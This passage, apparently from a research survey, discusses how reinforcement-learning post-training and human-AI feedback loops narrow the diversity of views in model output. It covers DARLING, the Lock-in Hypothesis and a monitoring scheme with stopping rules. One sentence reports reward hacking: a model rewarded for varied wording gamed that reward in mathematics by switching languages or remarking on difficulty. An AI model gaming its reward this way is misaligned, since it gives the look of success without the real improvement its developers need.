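Five of the eight answers to the radio dilemma recommend knocking, two the letter and one patience. If a judge scores these recommendations 5, 4 and 3, ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average of 4.5, so it raises the probability of knocking and lowers the other two. DARLING multiplies each score by the answer's diversity, which is 3/7 for knocking, 6/7 for the letter and 1 for patience. The rewards become 2.1, 3.4 and 3.0, with an average of 2.6, so training lowers the probability of knocking and raises the other two. The probabilities settle at about 49% knocking, 36% letter and 15% patience. An answer with a score of 1 would still disappear, because its reward could never exceed 1, which is below the average.

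The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version. The last column gives the number of answers with different meanings among several replies to the same prompt.

| Training | Win rate on an instruction-following test | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality score only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
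| Quality × variety of wording | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the original model's variety and improved quality more than training on quality alone did. Part of the gain came from not dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step that makes tiny differences between nearly equal answers affect training as much as large ones. Leaving that step in lowered one measure from 5.49 to 3.35. Rewarding varied wording worked less well, and in mathematics the model often exploited that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

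Neither DIVE nor DARLING has been shown to preserve variety of values. DIVE was tested only on mathematics. DARLING's classifier is closer to what a developer needs, but it can count one choice given for two reasons as two different answers. Asked four times for a shop that sells wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model said Amazon every time. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The paper describes the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. A model could earn the same reward by giving the same advice for eight different reasons.

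*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that this kind of gap matters in mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score for covering different solution approaches from 2.30 to 1.71. Methods that rewarded surface variety did not do significantly better, and coverage kept falling as training went on.

A more direct approach is to base the reward on the positions the model expresses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible perspectives. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* proposes a "pluralism target", a rough mixture of perspectives on a contested prompt. The model's answers should stay close to this mixture while training improves their quality. Both methods require someone to list the perspectives, and the pluralism target also requires someone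 to decide how common each should be.

### Human data that is no longer independent

Several of these remedies assume that human data is independent of models, which may not remain true. Liu and Han cite an industry analysis of 900,000 web pages first found in April 2025, where a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Text that people write themselves can also reflect a model's views if they have adopted them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs again, until a population settles on views that new evidence can hardly change.

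Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone. Let $p_t$ be the certainty that comes from one's own observations, $q_t$ a person's total certainty and $q^{\text{AI}}_t$ the AI's. Then

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_t$$

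where $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. The mistake is double counting. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views. Over two steps, certainty comes back to them multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, borrowed certainty grows exponentially while observations add only a fixed amount per step, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. At 0.15, borrowed certainty more than doubles every two steps.

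The researchers point out that the model leaves out conversations between people and that trust may shrink as groups grow. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which contested values may not have, so it applies to them mainly as an account of how confidence and agreement can grow without new reasons.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. Another copy of the model, which the agents regarded as an expert, read all their opinions and sent them a summary, and the agents revised their views. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly clustered around 0.9.

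This is clear narrowing, but feedback may not be the only cause. The group started at 0.5, so it had no clear leaning to amplify, and simple averaging would have left it near the middle. One model played both the people and the expert, so part of the shift could come from that model's own leaning.

For real-world evidence, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They analyzed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. A model extracted the concepts in people's messages and marked the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree of clusters and measured the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts in the tree.

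Among users of GPT-4, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year, but among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new model version. Among the most active 1% of users, after adjusting for other factors, all six measures pointed down, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not ($p = 0.07$).

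Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, "partially supporting the hypothesis", and they don't know why diversity dropped at the switches. Their measure also tracks which subjects people raise but not which sides they take. They recommend randomized experiments with users, which would be a better test.

Developers running a training loop need to know where their human data comes from. Text from before the loop began, or from before chatbots were common, can't have been influenced by the loop, but it leaves out views that people have formed since it was written. Human raters can record their own opinion before they see any model's answer.

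### A monitoring scheme for a social-feedback loop

A developer needs a fixed set of test questions, some settled and some contested, that never enter training. Each contested question also needs a list of positions, preferably drawn from human answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that builds such lists by extracting individual opinions from crowd discussions and grouping them into positions. A model then judges which positions an answer expresses, so one answer can count towards several.

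Before round one, the developer samples 100 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, with no cutoff and a separate random seed for each answer. Running the first round twice with different seeds shows how much the measurements vary by chance. Liu and Han used a similar comparison to separate real effects from noise. No experiment has tested stopping rules for this kind of loop, so the thresholds in the table are only starting points.

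| What to measure | Before round one | After every round | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | Share of each position, effective number of positions, average and spread | The same, compared with round zero | A position that had at least 5% disappears, or the effective number falls by a quarter |
| Direction | Average position on each scale | Change since round zero | The average keeps moving one way and the total change clearly exceeds the noise |
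| Steering | Whether the model can argue for each reasonable position | The same | It can no longer do so for one of them |
| Settled questions | Share of unacceptable answers | The same | The share rises |
| Judge | Scores for pairs of equally good answers that take opposite sides | The same, using the newest answers | The judge consistently favours one side |
| Simulated people | Share who express the values in their descriptions | The same | The share drops or their reactions become nearly identical |
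| Quality | Human ratings of coherence and usefulness | Ratings of a small sample | Quality falls, even if variety rises |

Each round has to be compared with round zero, because a loop that loses 5% of its effective positions per round looks harmless from one round to the next but has lost 40% after ten rounds. Small changes in the early rounds don't rule out later narrowing either, since the traits that Roe and colleagues amplified with DPO hardly grew in the first cycles.

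False alarms are likely if the test set is large. A position with a 5% share is missing from 100 answers about 0.6% of the time by chance, so with 50 such positions, the chance that at least one seems to have disappeared is roughly one in four. Before stopping the loop, the developer can sample another 100 answers to that question. If the position is missing again, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

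The same position labels can show where the range narrowed. If the candidate answers are already narrower than the model's ordinary answers, the problem is in the simulation or the sampling settings. If the kept answers are much narrower than the candidates, the problem is the judge. If the retrained model is narrower than its training data, the problem is the training method, and milder training settings or a restart from the original weights may help. When the candidates have become nearly identical, adding answers from the base model can restore the range, but the judge needs to be fixed first or it will remove the added answers again.

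After stopping training, the developer should go back to the last round that passed the checks, because variety lost early is hard to recover by sampling more later. Going back is much easier if the developer has saved the weights and all candidate answers from every round, including those the judge rejected.
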